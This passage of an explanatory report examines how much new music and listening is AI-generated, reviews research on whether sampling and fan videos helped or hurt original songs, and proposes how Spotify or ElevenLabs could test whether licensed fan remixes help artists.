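*Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) gives Apple Music's figures for both. *Study shows 40% of music released in July was AI generated* (Nguyen, 2026) reports an estimate for new releases. The table also includes Deezer's figures, which RouteNote and Michigan Public reported, and Lubnina's range for Russia.

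| Where | Date | AI share of new music | AI share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | June 2025 | About 30% | 0.5% |
| Deezer | Spring 2026 | 44% | Under 3%, most of it fraudulent |
| New releases | July 2026 | 40% | Not reported |
| Apple Music | August 2026 | A third | Under 0.5% |
| Russian music services | November 2026 | 5% to 40% | Not reported |

The Russian estimates differ by a factor of eight. Some of this difference is probably real, since a service that pays for AI tracks will attract more of them than one that does not. The rest may come from how the tracks are counted. One company may include songs with an AI vocal over human playing, while another counts only tracks that are entirely AI-generated, and detectors miss tracks from some generators.

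A high share of uploads is almost no evidence of demand, because making and uploading a track costs almost nothing. The share of plays is better evidence. If bots produced most of the AI plays on Deezer, people playing AI tracks accounted for less than 1.5% of all plays on the service.

Surveys suggest that people listen to much more AI music than streaming services' figures indicate. In a survey by the bank Morgan Stanley, 60% of people aged 18 to 29 said they listened to AI music, for about three hours a week, compared with 4% of those over 65, according to RouteNote. Listeners found most of it on YouTube and TikTok, which may explain why so little of it appears in Deezer's and Apple's figures. The three-hour figure may be inaccurate, because people are poor at estimating how long they spend on things. MusicRadar's *The kids are alright?* pointed out that the survey counted only AI music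 that people knew they were hearing, so the true total could be higher.

Many people do not know whether they listen to AI music. In the Deezer survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. These are different groups of people, and a single track among hundreds was enough to be counted in the second figure. Most likely, many listeners play a little AI music, often by accident.

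Individual AI tracks can still become hits. In September, Kommersant FM reported that sexually explicit AI songs were breaking listening records on Russian streaming services, and Lubnina wrote in November that AI songs had secured a place in the Russian charts. An AI-made Afro-soul cover of "Papaoutai", a 2013 song by the Belgian singer Stromae, entered streaming charts in early 2026. The cover is particularly relevant because listeners chose an AI version of a song many of them already knew.

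AI music also gets too few plays to have displaced much human music so far. At Apple's rate, human musicians would have lost under 0.5% of plays even if every AI play had replaced one of theirs. The larger numbers often quoted are forecasts. For example, a 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' collecting societies, predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028.

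However, an average across all music could hide a large effect on one artist. A dance version of Anna's ballad competes mainly with the original, unlike a generic AI track for studying, which competes with thousands of other recordings.

### What earlier kinds of reuse did to sales

Researchers have studied what happened to songs when other people reused them, but they have not yet studied licensed AI versions. The best-known research concerns *All Day*, an album that the American producer Girl Talk built from more than 350 unlicensed samples of other people's songs and gave away online in 2010.

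In *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (2019), Mike Schuster, David Mitchell and Kenneth Brown used the album to study sampling and concluded that it increased sales of the original songs. In an earlier paper, Schuster had found that the songs sold better in the year after the album's release than in the year before, with a statistical confidence of 92.5%, a little below the 95% that researchers usually require.

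There are good reasons to doubt that AI versions would have the same effect. A fan's AI version can run for the song's full length, while Girl Talk usually played only a few seconds, so a listener who liked the sample had to find the original to hear the rest. Girl Talk also chose his samples with skill, and most of the songs were already well known. A remix service might produce 10,000 versions of one song, most of them by people with no musical training. And in 2010 a curious listener often bought a download, which counted as a sale however often she played it. Today she might stream the original once.

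Fan-made videos are a closer comparison. Kris Erickson, Martin Kretschmer and Dinusha Mendis examined about 8,300 YouTube parodies of songs that charted in Britain in 2011. Their 2013 study for the UK government found no evidence that the parodies took viewers from the official videos. Songs with more parodies tended to have larger audiences, but that may be because people parody songs that are already popular.

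Tobias Kretschmer and Christian Peukert avoided this problem by using two sudden changes in Germany. In 2009 a dispute with GEMA led YouTube to block nearly all music videos there. In 2013 the video service Vevo arrived, and many artists' videos became available overnight. The researchers estimated that access to online videos raised recorded-music sales by about 5% to 10%, and that user-uploaded videos helped as much as official ones.

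R. Scott Hiller found the opposite for best-selling albums. Warner's songs were missing from YouTube for most of 2009, and its best-selling albums sold more than they otherwise would have. A free video can introduce people to a song, but it can also satisfy those who would have bought it. Both studies also concern videos that mostly contained the original recording, so viewers who liked the song were already hearing what the label sold. Someone who loves an AI techno version of a ballad hasn't necessarily heard the original, and may find it boring.

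### New listeners or a cheaper song

Söderström promises artists from the 1980s and 1990s that fan versions will make their songs popular again. This has happened with simpler alterations. "Sure Thing", by the American singer Miguel, reached number 36 in the US singles chart in 2011. After a sped-up version spread on TikTok, the song climbed to number 11 in 2023.

In a 2024 Deloitte survey, about 75% of Generation Z and Millennial respondents said they had searched for an artist's music after hearing it somewhere such as in a film, a game or another user's video. The survey asked whether they had ever done this, so it does not measure how likely a given remix is to lead a listener to the original. Spotify's plan to link each remix to the original should make that more likely. On the ElevenLabs platform, fans may have to open another app to hear the original unless Universal also licenses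 the originals for ordinary listening.

The successes are also easy to remember, while the thousands of old songs that people sped up with no effect go unreported. In the German study, online videos disproportionately helped new artists and mainstream music. If fan versions work the same way, a new singer would benefit more than a half-forgotten band from 1987, and Söderström would be making his offer to the wrong people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the videos mostly spread songs unchanged, and an old song may need a new arrangement.

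The opposing argument is that a song loses value when there are too many versions of it. Listeners who search for a title may have to pick the original out of a long list, and overexposure may turn the song into a joke. Citigroup considers labels more exposed than streaming services to this kind of loss, and lists the erosion of their intellectual property's value among the risks of unchecked AI. That is a bank's opinion about AI in general, and labels hope licensed remixes will help keep AI in check. Still, there is a real conflict of interest, because Spotify gains when people listen longer to any version, while an artist may care a great deal which version they play.

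Harm to an artist's reputation is the least studied effect. MAX found that 35% of Generation Z would stop liking a song after learning that AI created it. This may not harm the original if those listeners go back to the version the artist sang, but it would be more worrying if they blamed the artist for allowing the AI version. The Deezer survey suggests that fans distinguish between uses, since 45% of people found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, and 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to create a full track with little human involvement. A fan remix fits neither description because the artist did not make it.

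Charts could become another source of resentment. In the Deezer survey, 60% of streaming users thought fully AI tracks should stay out of the major charts. Spotify intends to count plays of fan versions toward the original on its own charts, so if a singer reached number one, people might think she had cheated.

### What a trial would have to measure

Spotify could settle much of this argument with an experiment. It plans to release its tool to some users first, and if it chose them at random, it could compare their listening with that of similar users without it. Letting people volunteer would make the comparison misleading, because volunteers are likely to be unusually devoted fans whose listening was already different.

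The table shows what such a trial might find among one artist's regular listeners. The numbers are invented, and each is the average number of plays per person per month.

| What people played | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original recordings | 10.0 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Fan versions of her songs | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Other artists' music | 490.0 | 489.9 | −0.1 |
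| **Everything** | **500.0** | **500.5** | **+0.5** |

Of every ten plays of a fan version, four replaced a play of one of her originals, one replaced a play of another artist's song and five were extra listening. Spotify could truthfully announce that plays of her music had risen 6%, even though plays of her own recordings had fallen 4%. Ignoring small changes in the pool, she would earn more overall only if a play of a fan version earned her more than 40% of what a play of an original does. An artist deciding whether to join would therefore need to see all four rows.

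The trial would have to be large, because people's listening varies so much. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much plays differ from person to person, and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. If σ is 30 plays a month, detecting the fall of 0.4 in the table would take 90,000 people with the tool and 90,000 without. Detecting a fall of 0.1 would take 1.44 million in each group. Spotify has enough subscribers for that, but the test would work only if enough of them regularly listen to the artist.

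This design would still miss some of the benefit Söderström expects. He hopes that people who never open the tool will discover artists by hearing fans' remixes. Spotify plans to let every user play these remixes, so people in the comparison group would hear them too. To measure discovery, Spotify could instead allow remixing first for a randomly chosen group of participating artists, add the rest six months later, and compare plays of the two groups' original songs in the meantime. Choosing individual songs would be less reliable, because fans might leave one of an artist's songs for another that they can remix.

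ElevenLabs could not run the first kind of trial alone, because people play most of the originals on other companies' services. The second kind would suit it better, because Universal already receives figures from Spotify and Apple for each recording. Universal could open some artists' catalogues on the new platform before others and see whether streams of the original songs rose or fell.

Either company would need to keep counting for several months, since people may play with a new tool for a few weeks and then forget it. It should separate people who make versions from those who only hear them, because someone who spends an evening reworking a chorus may play the original far more often for a while, which could make the tool look better for the artist than it is. It should also count the new listeners that older artists hope to gain, meaning people who had not played the artist for a year,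 heard a fan version, and were still playing her originals three months later.

Damage to an artist's reputation would not show up in play counts until it was well advanced. To detect it earlier, the service could ask random groups of listeners what they think of the artist after they hear either her original or a selection of fan versions. The selection should include ordinary and bad versions as well as the most popular ones, because someone looking for her song might find any of them.
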